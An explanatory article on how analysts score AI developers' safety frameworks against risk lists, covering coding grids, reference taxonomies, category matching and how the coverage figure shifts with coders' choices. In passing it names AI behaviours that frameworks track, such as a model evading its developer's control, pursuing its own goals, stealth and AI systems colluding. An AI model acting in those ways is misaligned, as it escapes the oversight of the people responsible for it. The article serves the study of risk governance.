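# How Analysts Measure the Risk Coverage of AI Safety Frameworks

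## Safety frameworks, risk lists and coverage figures

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it watches for in its most capable models and what it will do if one of those risks becomes imminent. Companies write these documents without a common template, so they differ in length, vocabulary and scope. To compare them, analysts read each framework against a list of AI risks and count how many of the listed risks it deals with. They usually report the count as a percentage, called the coverage figure. This figure depends partly on the documents and partly on several decisions by the analyst, so two careful analysts can get rather different figures from the same documents.

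### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rely on "if-then commitments". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, gives a typical example. If a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The capability level that triggers this response is called the threshold. The tests that show whether a model has reached it are evaluations, and the measures that follow are safeguards.

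OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm counts as "High" and needs safeguards and security controls. A model that could create unprecedented pathways to severe harm counts as "Critical", and OpenAI commits to halting its further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. Other developers set their thresholds differently. Magic, which builds coding models, ties them to scores on capability benchmarks. NVIDIA, the chip maker, scores each model's risk from 1 to 5, and models with the top two scores need a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit leader or an independent committee.

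### From voluntary pledge to legal duty

METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the others trace back to the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day. Four more joined later. Each signatory committed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the copy of the text in the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories were to state the thresholds at which a severe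 risk would become intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all.

The commitments do not list severe risks. Each company drew up its own list, which is why coverage varies.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. METR also counts 12: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists two other signatories separately, IBM because it had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung because its framework concerns AI that runs on devices. An analyst who included both would average over 14 documents instead of 12.

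Two legal texts have since given frameworks more weight. The first is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must describe and justify risk tiers, outline the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when the developer's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.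 Signatories must identify risks through their own process and must also always assess four "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The second text is California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Under the statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), this is a risk that a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident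 must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

So a framework could cover every risk that California defines as catastrophic but leave out harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the European Code has to assess. Its coverage would be complete under California's definition but incomplete under the Code.

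### What frameworks are generally found to cover

Bengio and colleagues report that most frameworks concentrate on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover unlawful discrimination at scale (NVIDIA) or child sexual exploitation (Cohere, which sells AI to businesses). Several developers revised their frameworks in 2025 to add harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or a model's ability to replicate itself. The frameworks place less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery, though Bengio and colleagues regard both as prominent risks.

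METR's December 2025 list of covered risks shows the pattern clearly. By a count of its entries, 11 of the 12 frameworks name biological or chemical weapons in some form, and Cohere's does not. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's name manipulation. Between six and eight cover autonomy, depending on whether "loss of control" and "automated AI research" are the same risk. METR's table reasonably leaves that question open because it is meant to record each developer's own terms, but an analyst has to settle it to calculate a percentage.

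### The grid and the fraction

Analysts settle such questions with content analysis, a social science method for turning text into data. The analyst first writes a codebook, a set of rules for which code a passage should receive and why. Coders, who may be people or language models, then read the documents and apply the rules. For risk coverage, the result is a grid with a row for each framework and a column for each risk on the reference list, the taxonomy against which the frameworks are measured. Each cell holds the code for one framework and one risk.

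In the simplest scheme the code is 1 if the framework covers the risk and 0 if it does not. With *n* frameworks and *m* risks, the coverage figure is the number of covered cells divided by the number of all cells:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n \times m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the code for framework *i* and risk *j*.

A small example shows how much the formula leaves open. It compares four frameworks against a reference list made up of the European Code's four specified systemic risks. The entries below follow METR's December 2025 list, except for the remark on Anthropic's cyber entry, which comes from Bengio and colleagues.

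| Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | yes | "under assessment" | automated AI research only | no |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | yes | yes | yes, as misalignment | yes |
| Meta | chemical and biological only | yes | no | no |
| G42 | biological only | yes | no | no |

A strict coder, who gives a 1 only where the framework plainly addresses the whole risk, finds 7 covered cells out of 16, or 44%. A generous coder, who also accepts the four partial entries, finds 11, or 69%. The figure also depends on which source the coder uses for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. METR quotes the "initial list" of dangerous capabilities in G42's framework, which has two entries, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues' summary table adds a third entry, autonomous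 operation and advanced manipulation. If the generous coder follows that table, two more cells count as covered and the figure rises to 81%.

These coders applied different rules for "covered" and, in G42's case, readers interpreted the framework differently, but none of the coders made a mistake. The result also depends on which risks are listed. None of the four frameworks names unlawful discrimination, so adding it as a fifth column would change the generous coder's result from 11 cells out of 16 to 11 out of 20, or 55%. The breadth of each category also affects the result, because Meta's entry is a partial match for "CBRN" but would be a full match for "chemical weapons". So does the version of the framework used. The grid uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while by June 2026 METR's index, *Published company policies*, listed version 3.1. Finally, the formula gives every cell the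 same weight, so a missing entry for pandemic weapons lowers a framework's score as much as any other missing entry. An analyst who finds that absurd can assign different weights, but would have to justify them.

### Three things that coverage is not

The first is a count of policy elements, which can look almost identical on the page. METR's best-known table runs the same 12 frameworks against nine components that a framework might have. In the December 2025 edition METR found:

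| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up the trained model) | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out the model's full capability | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
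| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

That makes 89 filled cells out of 108, or 82%. The columns are parts of a policy, not risks, so this figure doesn't measure the industry's risk coverage. A framework can have more of these elements than another and still name fewer areas of risk. Meta's has all nine elements and names two areas of risk, while NVIDIA's has five elements and names four areas. Counts of elements are also no more stable than counts of risks. METR's March 2025 edition covered the same 12 developers but had 84 filled cells, with accountability marked for 10 developers instead of 12. Some developers revised their frameworks between the two editions, and the totals alone don't show whether a change came from new text or a new reading of old text.

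Coverage also differs from the quality of risk management. Microsoft and xAI both get a 1 for CBRN. Microsoft describes four levels of risk by how much a model would help different kinds of people. At "High", for instance, a model gives a meaningful uplift to a moderately skilled person working on a known threat. xAI sets its thresholds as scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. It is debatable which approach would catch a dangerous model sooner, and the grid can't be used to settle this. Bengio and colleagues list other differences that the scores don't reflect, including how often developers run evaluations, how much margin they leave before a threshold, and whether the final response is to pause development or to delete the model's weights. SaferAI, a non-profit, grades developers on similar questions.

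A revision can also lower a framework's coverage without showing whether the developer manages risk any worse. METR's March list for OpenAI included persuasion, but its December list, which follows the second version of OpenAI's framework, does not. Any analyst whose coding scheme includes manipulation would record lower coverage. Whether the change makes anyone less safe depends on how severe the risk was and on what OpenAI does about persuasion outside its framework.

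Finally, a company may cover a risk on paper and not do what it wrote. A coverage figure is based only on the published text, so it would be the same whether or not the company follows its framework. The Seoul commitments require signatories to explain what part outsiders play in judging the adequacy of the framework and, separately, the company's adherence to it. The European Code makes the same distinction in its regular framework assessments. California forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. There is little evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to most frameworks being new, public information being scarce and external audits not being standardised, and they cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments.

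### Who uses the figures

The demand for coverage figures comes from people who must judge frameworks from the outside, since neither the European Code nor SB 53 requires anyone to compute one. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability, but transparency achieves little unless somebody reads what the companies publish. METR hopes that its index will allow "dialogue, comparison, and critique". When the Seoul commitments came out, Ben Garfinkel, director of the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

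The grid's columns are probably more useful to researchers and policymakers. If only two of 12 frameworks mention a risk, it may warrant a new rule, or at least a question to the other ten companies. Journalists and campaigners tend to want the rows, because each row gives a company a score and the scores can be ranked. The ranking is far more sensitive to how each document is read. In the small grid above, a second reading of one document raised G42's coverage from half of the list to all of it, level with Google DeepMind.

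## Choosing the reference list

Analysts can choose from several published lists of risks for the columns of the grid. The shortest has three entries, while the longest sorts more than 1,700 risks into 24 categories. The lists also differ in purpose. Some are meant to record every AI risk that anyone had described, others to specify which risks a developer must address or to summarise what developers already cover. A list's purpose matters as much as its length, because it determines whether an empty cell indicates a problem.

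### Where the lists come from

The most ambitious list is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains how they made it. In April 2024 they searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. They then followed citations to and from those documents and asked experts what was missing. They excluded documents that covered only one sector or type of risk, and any that weren't in English. They copied every risk from the remaining documents as it was presented there. The current version has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

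To sort the risks, the team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues and changed it wherever a risk didn't fit. The taxonomy had six areas: discrimination, information hazards, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harm. It had no good place for AI systems that fail or pursue their own goals, so the team added a seventh domain for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

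The number of subdomains changed during drafting. One draft had 24, the next had 22, and the version published in August 2024 had 23. The 24-subdomain draft listed lethal autonomous weapons separately, while the published version groups them with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. Late in the process, the team also split one subdomain in two to separate AI systems that act against human goals from those that only have dangerous capabilities. Another team could reasonably have sorted the same risks into 15 subdomains or 40. The current taxonomy still doesn't cover every risk, since 219 of the 1,725 (13%) have no code from it.

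The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks into three broader categories: malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions (such as loss of control) and systemic risks (such as labour market effects). Bengio and colleagues wrote it to summarise the evidence, so its choice of risks depends partly on the state of the research.

The European Code of Practice combines a fixed list of four specified systemic risks with a procedure for identifying others. The Future of Life Institute describes this procedure in a comparison of developers' frameworks with the Code. The developer starts with data that does not depend on the particular model. It considers the nature of each possible risk and its sources, which are what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow it to do. It then writes scenarios for each identified risk. Its evaluations should include open-ended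 testing, which may find behaviour nobody was looking for.

Only the four specified risks make usable columns, because the rest of the list differs between developers. Counting the rest would also penalize developers that look for more risks. Suppose two developers both cover the four specified risks. One identifies six more and addresses three of them, so it scores 7 out of 10, while the other looks for no further risks and scores 4 out of 4.

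The shortest list is in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body, and the report names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report lists three domains on which the Forum sees a consensus emerging: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes both AI systems that act against human intentions and the full automation of AI research.

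AIR 2024 is an older candidate, a taxonomy that Zeng, Klyman and colleagues drew from government regulations and company policies. It is now mainly of historical interest. Slattery and colleagues cite it in the supplement to their review, which they still update.

### Descriptive, normative and derived lists

The Repository includes any risk that somebody has put in a general classification of AI risks, whether or not it is likely, serious or an AI developer's responsibility. For instance, the welfare and rights of AI systems appear in only two of the 74 documents but have their own subdomain, just as weapons and cyberattacks do. This breadth helps analysts find risks that the whole industry has overlooked, but it doesn't help them decide which of those omissions anyone ought to correct. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of the risks.

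A normative list contains the risks that a framework ought to treat, so it needs a source for that judgement. For the Code's four specified risks, the source is an official text that developers can choose to sign. Another possible source is expert judgement, which the MIT group has used to try to turn its descriptive list into something closer to a normative one. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) coded the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies against the Repository's 24 subdomains. They then compared the results with a Delphi study, a survey that asks experts the same questions over several rounds. In it, 272 experts rated how probable and severe the harm from each risk would be between 2025 and 2030, how vulnerable each economic sector was, and who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

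The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (developers or states racing at the expense of safety), weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. An analyst could keep only those five. A cut-off based on the chance of catastrophe would shorten the list much less. If business continues as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These estimates probably warrant some caution, since most of the risks have no track record to check a forecast against, which is also why Saeri and colleagues turned to experts.

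A list derived from the frameworks themselves almost guarantees high coverage. The Frontier Model Forum reports that every member's framework includes risks from at least two of the Forum's three domains. With six members, a grid of frameworks by domains has 18 cells, and at least 12 are filled. If a mention counts as coverage, then coverage is at least two-thirds, no matter what else the frameworks leave out.

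A developer also gets no credit on such a list for going further than its peers. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework names harmful manipulation, but this doesn't count towards its coverage because manipulation is not one of the Forum's three domains. The Forum expects to add domains as consensus develops, so manipulation would get a column once most members already had it in their frameworks. A derived list can still show which developer departs from common practice, but it misses any risk that they all omit.

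Some reference lists are partly derived from the kinds of documents they are used to assess. AIR 2024 combined company policies with government rules, so an analyst who scored company documents against it would partly be comparing companies with themselves. The Repository has the same problem to a lesser extent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, among the nine documents added that December. Anyone who codes that framework against the Repository is therefore using a list partly based on it. This hardly matters in practice, because the framework is one of 74 sources and the December update added no subdomains.

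### From a low figure to a gap

Most people who compute a coverage figure want to draw a conclusion from it: this framework covers few of the listed risks, so it has a gap. Neil Thompson, one of the Repository's authors, described a use of this kind when the list came out. He told ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that his group planned to look for shortcomings in how organisations respond, such as everyone focusing on one type of risk while "overlooking others of similar importance". The last three words are easy to skip, but the conclusion depends on them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

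1. The list is sound, meaning that it contains the risks that matter and counts each of them once.
2. Each risk on it is the developer's responsibility.
3. A safety framework is the right document in which to deal with that risk.
4. The coder has read the framework correctly.

An empty cell is a gap only if all four premises hold for it, and whether they hold can vary from cell to cell. Even if each premise held for four out of five empty cells, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41% of them.

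The best reason to doubt that a low figure on the Repository is alarming is that its own source documents also score low on average. Slattery and colleagues checked how many of the 24 subdomains each document covers and found an average of 8, with a range from 1 to 20. These documents were written to classify AI risks, so a framework that covers eight subdomains is about as broad as the average specialist taxonomy.

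The reply is that a list merged from 74 documents should be longer than any one of them, and that the shortcomings of academic taxonomies don't excuse a developer's. Slattery and colleagues take this view, reading the low average as a sign that existing taxonomies are partial and could leave gaps in how organisations manage risk. That seems right, but it also means that 33% coverage isn't abnormal, so the case for a gap has to rest on which cells are empty. It would be reasonable to check the top five risks in the Delphi ranking first.

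Some entries in a reference list describe failures by parties other than the AI company. The Repository's "governance failure", for example, means regulation and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, which a company can't fix by passing laws. Inequality depends on employers and governments at least as much as on the model's developer. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations show due diligence by documenting how they address each "relevant" subdomain, which allows for these differences in responsibility.

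However, Saeri and colleagues report that the experts in the Delphi study assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it. Competitive dynamics are a good example of a shared responsibility, since developers do much of the competing. The Frontier Model Forum treats these dynamics as a practical problem for frameworks. It warns that fixed risk thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful, while thresholds that move with the rest of the industry could let risk gradually increase.

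An analyst can meet the objection by removing risks that are clearly someone else's responsibility, but this doesn't change coverage much. Removing governance failure and inequality raises the coverage of a framework that addresses eight of the remaining risks from 33% to 36%.

**The right document.** The developers' main defence is that a safety framework was never meant to cover everything. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many developers have other policies for the broad run of AI risks, and that frameworks add a layer of scrutiny for the worst ones. It gives four features that make a risk suitable:

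- The model adds risk beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, with deaths or injuries on a large scale or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible pathway to that harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, leaving little time to react.

A good argument for this is that holding back a model once it reaches a threshold suits a capability that no model has yet and that could do terrible damage as soon as it appears. It suits discrimination much less well, because models already discriminate to some degree and developers have to keep reducing it with each release. The Forum adds that countries broadly agree about extreme risks, while culture may shape how people see other risks from AI.

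There is also some evidence that developers mention the broader risks outside their frameworks. Frameworks rarely mention discrimination, but 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in Saeri and colleagues' sample acknowledge it somewhere in their public documents. Only 15% acknowledge misalignment. However, a company counts as acknowledging a risk even if it describes no response to it. The sample also leaves out several leading developers because they aren't listed on a stock exchange.

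Critics answer that developers choose the scope that suits them. The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 versions of five frameworks and found that Google DeepMind's and xAI's describe no formal process for choosing risks. Google DeepMind refers to "early research" that identified the areas most likely to lead to severe harm. Meta, by contrast, requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. Meta is a member of the Forum, and its criteria are close to the Forum's four features, so the industry's test for what belongs in a framework looks a lot like one that a tested company applies to itself.

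The test is also loose enough that companies can apply it and reach different answers. Google and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, while Anthropic considers it too poorly understood to include. Members also disagree on what counts as severe. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar figure is roughly ten times the Forum's and a hundred times the $1 billion in California's law.

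The requirement that harm be sudden or irreversible affects the scope most. Under it, developers can easily leave out harms that build up slowly, such as the centralisation of power, which the Delphi experts put among the most severe. A developer could say that these harms belong in another policy, but that defence only works if that policy exists. Saeri and colleagues found that almost no company in their sample acknowledged the centralisation of power or competitive dynamics in any of the coded documents. Most of those companies don't build frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence about the ones that do.

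On balance, the developers have a good case for keeping the document narrow, though this doesn't justify any particular list of risks. An empty cell matters little if another published policy covers the missing risk. The critics have the better argument when no such policy exists and the experts rate the risk as severe.

Even a careful coder may struggle to decide which subdomain a passage belongs in. The Repository has one subdomain for the use of AI in cyberattacks and weapons and another for dangerous capabilities, which include cyber-offence and weapons development. A framework's threshold for cyber-offence could count towards either or both. Slattery and colleagues put each of their own risks in the single most relevant category. An analyst who applies this rule to frameworks will report lower coverage than one who counts a passage in every subdomain it fits. Slattery and colleagues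 also say that nobody has formally tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with their taxonomy.

Coding mistakes are the easiest to correct. A critic can reread the passage and propose a different code, and if the analyst has published the codebook, the two can use it to settle the disagreement. They can't decide by rereading whether addressing the centralisation of power is a developer's job.

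### When the list changes

Some lists keep growing after publication. The Repository had 23 subdomains when it came out and now has 24:

| Version | Documents | Risks in the database | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 23 |
| December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 74 | over 1,700 | 24 |

The second version of the repository still had 23 subdomains, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the repository gained a new subdomain when it expanded to 65 documents. This subdomain covers multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact and, for example, collude or set off a chain of failures.

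A framework that covers 8 of the original 23 subdomains has 34.8% coverage. The new list adds a 24th subdomain, on interacting AI systems. If the framework doesn't address that subject, its coverage falls to 8 out of 24, or 33.3%. If it does, its coverage rises to 9 out of 24, or 37.5%. A chart of the two years would show a slight decline or a modest improvement, even though the developer hasn't changed the framework.

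The effect on an average over many frameworks has a simple form. Let *c* be the coverage figure on the old list of *m* risks, and let *s* be the share of frameworks that cover the new risk. If all the old codes stay the same, then

$$\text{new figure} - \text{old figure} = \frac{s - c}{m + 1}$$

Adding a risk to the list lowers the coverage figure whenever that risk is less widely covered than the average risk already listed. One addition to a list of 23 can't change the figure by more than about four percentage points, but it can lower the figure for a list of four by far more, as happened when unlawful discrimination became the fifth column of the small grid.

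The formula also shows why coverage can change differently depending on the type of list. People who maintain a descriptive list tend to add risks that few have written about yet, so *s* is low and coverage falls. For example, only 7% of the Repository's source documents discuss multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that governance documents also cover these risks relatively poorly, and suggests that such patterns may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debates or how well it fits established regulatory concepts. A derived list gains an entry only when most frameworks already include it, so *s* is high and coverage stays high. Two analysts who follow the same frameworks for five years could therefore report opposite trends if they use different types of list.

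In practice the old codes may change. The definition of multi-agent risks includes new security vulnerabilities and cascading failures, and a coder in 2024 would have had to file a sentence about either under AI security or a lack of robustness. If such a sentence was the only reason a framework got credit for robustness, moving it to the new subdomain empties the robustness cell and fills the multi-agent cell. The total number of covered risks stays the same, but someone comparing the columns could think the developer had changed its priorities.

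Counting individual database entries is much less reliable than counting subdomains, because the number of entries more than doubled in 16 months and many entries are different authors' descriptions of the same hazard. In the first version, about 60 entries (8%) covered unfair discrimination and misrepresentation.

The remedy is to name the version of the list next to every figure and never to compare figures from different versions. When a new version comes out, the analyst can rescore the older frameworks on it, or score one year's frameworks on both lists to measure how much the new list changes the figures, much as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. Rescoring is fairly quick if the analyst has kept the passage behind each code; otherwise, somebody has to read all the frameworks again.

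## Granularity and the matching of categories

Before a coder can fill in a cell, someone has to decide which parts of a framework belong in which column. This is difficult because developers and the people who write reference lists seldom divide risks in the same way. Developers need thresholds that they can test a model against, so they mostly name capabilities. One threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, is reached when a model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. List-makers have no model to test, so they can sort risks in whatever way suits their readers. The Repository's subdomains include a harm (damage to the environment), a cause of harm (competitive dynamics) and a kind of misuse (fraud). *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's risk taxonomy, which sorts risks by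 whether they originate in a model's inputs, in the running of the model, in its outputs or outside the technology.

Suppose a chatbot helps a small group produce a pathogen. Google would call this "CBRN uplift", the Repository lists it under the use of AI for weapons, and the Atlas would probably class it as an output risk. A coder who looked only for identical category names would find no match among the three.

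The European Code lists capabilities separately from risks. Its safety chapter, in the copy titled *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 model tendencies and 13 circumstances, such as the number of users. The four specified systemic risks are on a separate list. For example, automating AI research is listed as a source of risk, while loss of control is one of the four systemic risks. A framework built around capabilities often resembles the list of sources more closely, but analysts would use the four risks as columns.

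### Four kinds of match

A crosswalk is a table that records which categories in two documents correspond and how closely. Let *F* be the set of scenarios that fall under a framework's category, and *L* the set that fall under an entry on the reference list. The framework then covers this share of the entry:

$$\frac{|F \cap L|}{|L|}$$

Nobody can actually count scenarios, but the fraction helps to work out what code each kind of match should earn.

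| Match | Framework's category compared with the entry | Share covered | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Same scenarios | 1 | Full |
| Broader | All of the entry's scenarios and others too | 1 | Full, unless the detailed text leaves the entry out |
| Narrower | Only some of the entry's scenarios | Between 0 and 1 | Partial |
| Related | Neither contains the other, though they overlap or one can lead to the other | From 0 to just under 1 | None, unless a passage deals with the overlap, which then earns partial |

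The codebook has to set the value of a "partial" match before coding starts. Half a point is a common-sense choice, but only a convention. Two categories from different authors almost never cover exactly the same scenarios, so the codebook also has to allow for small differences, or almost no pair will count as a full match.

The Atlas shows how to record such matches on a large scale. Bagehorn and colleagues wanted users to move easily between several taxonomies, including the Atlas, the MIT Repository and AIR 2024. They store the links in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), a table format in which each row holds a pair of categories, the type of match and its justification. Scripts convert the tables into data for a knowledge graph, a database of linked items, where a user can look up a risk and find its counterparts in other taxonomies. The match types usually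 come from a web vocabulary called SKOS, in which "broad match" means that the second category in the row is the broader one. If the framework's category comes first, this is the reverse of the meaning in the table above. A coder who overlooks the difference will give full credit for partial matches.

The Atlas's entry for hallucination, the production of false content by a model, links to "confabulation" in a taxonomy from the US standards body NIST and to "overreliance" in one from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The entry lists both as related risks, but confabulation is the closer match. It is more or less another word for hallucination, so an analyst could reasonably record an exact match. Overreliance is something users do, and although hallucination makes it more harmful, people can also rely too heavily on a model that is accurate but out of date, so this match is only related.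 If every link counted as coverage, a framework that dealt with hallucination would get credit for overreliance even if it never mentioned users.

Matching each framework directly to the list in use is safer than matching it through another list. For example, the Repository's subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks is broader than both Google's CBRN category and the Code's "cyber offence". An analyst who matched Google's framework to the Repository, and then the Repository to the Code, could end up matching CBRN risks such as nerve agents to "cyber offence".

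### One framework on three lists

Google DeepMind's framework makes a good test because it names more kinds of risk than most. The version in force is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It is the newest on *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's web page listing all the versions, and it was still the newest when Rijo checked in late September (*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, 2026).

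Version 3.0 had five domains: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and development (ML R&D), and an exploratory domain for misalignment. Version 3.1 has four, because Google merged the last two. An analyst counting headings would record a decline, although the merged domain still deals with misalignment.

The four domains contain seven thresholds. Five are "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The other two are lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

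The coding below is illustrative, and another coder could defend different choices. It assigns each threshold to the single best-fitting entry on each list, counts a match as exact despite small differences in wording, and counts a narrower match as full coverage.

| Threshold in version 3.1 | European Code | Repository subdomain | Repository domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (critical and tracked levels) | CBRN: exact | Weapons and cyberattacks: narrower | Malicious actors and misuse: narrower |
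| Cyber uplift | Cyber offence: exact | Weapons and cyberattacks: narrower | Malicious actors and misuse: narrower |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Harmful manipulation: exact | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale: narrower | Malicious actors and misuse: narrower |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked level) | Loss of control: narrower | AI pursuing its own goals: narrower | AI system safety, failures and limitations: narrower |
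| ML R&D acceleration and ML R&D automation | Loss of control: related | Dangerous capabilities: narrower | AI system safety, failures and limitations: narrower |

On the Code's list the framework covers 4 risks out of 4, or 100%. On the Repository's it covers 2 domains out of 7 (29%) and 4 subdomains out of 24 (17%). The full set of subdomains, with shortened names, looks like this:

| Repository domain | Covered | Not covered |
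|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | – | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | – | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | – | False information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks; influence at scale | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
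| Human-computer interaction | – | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | – | Centralisation of power; inequality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities | Lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

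The 100% is the most fragile of the three figures. The Code's CBRN entry includes accidents, while Google classes CBRN under misuse by threat actors. The manipulation threshold concerns people whose beliefs change "over the course of interactions with the model", so it may not include propaganda that a model writes for people who never use it. The stealth threshold covers only one route to loss of control. If the coder gives full credit only where the framework covers the whole entry, only cyber offence qualifies and the figure falls to 25%. Giving the other three half a point each raises it to 63%. The strictest reading seems too harsh, since hardly any framework could satisfy it, but it shows how much the figure depends on the coder's tolerance for small differences.

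Most of the fall from 100% to 17% comes from the Repository's wider scope. The Code's four risks correspond roughly to about five of the Repository's subdomains. These are the four that the framework covers and, because the Code mentions personalised targeting, the one for fraud and targeted manipulation. The framework covers four of these five, or 80%. The drop from 80% to 17% comes from the other 19 subdomains, on subjects such as privacy and inequality.

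Granularity has a smaller effect, which is easiest to see in the subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks. Google has separate thresholds for the two, and they fill two of the Code's four cells but only one of the Repository's 24. Suppose an analyst splits a covered entry into *k* parts, of which the framework covers *j*. If the framework previously covered *c* entries out of *m*, the new figure is

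$$\frac{c - 1 + j}{m + k - 1}$$

Splitting a combined entry for weapons and cyberattacks in two gives the framework a coverage of 5 out of 25, or 20%. Splitting it into chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks gives the same framework 8 out of 28, or 29%. Leaving it whole and dividing unfair discrimination into five kinds instead gives 4 out of 28, or 14%. Counting every entry equally therefore gives more weight to the risks that the list's makers divided most finely, even if they never meant to rank them.

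### Does automated AI research count as loss of control?

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, so coders can't settle the question by looking up an accepted definition.

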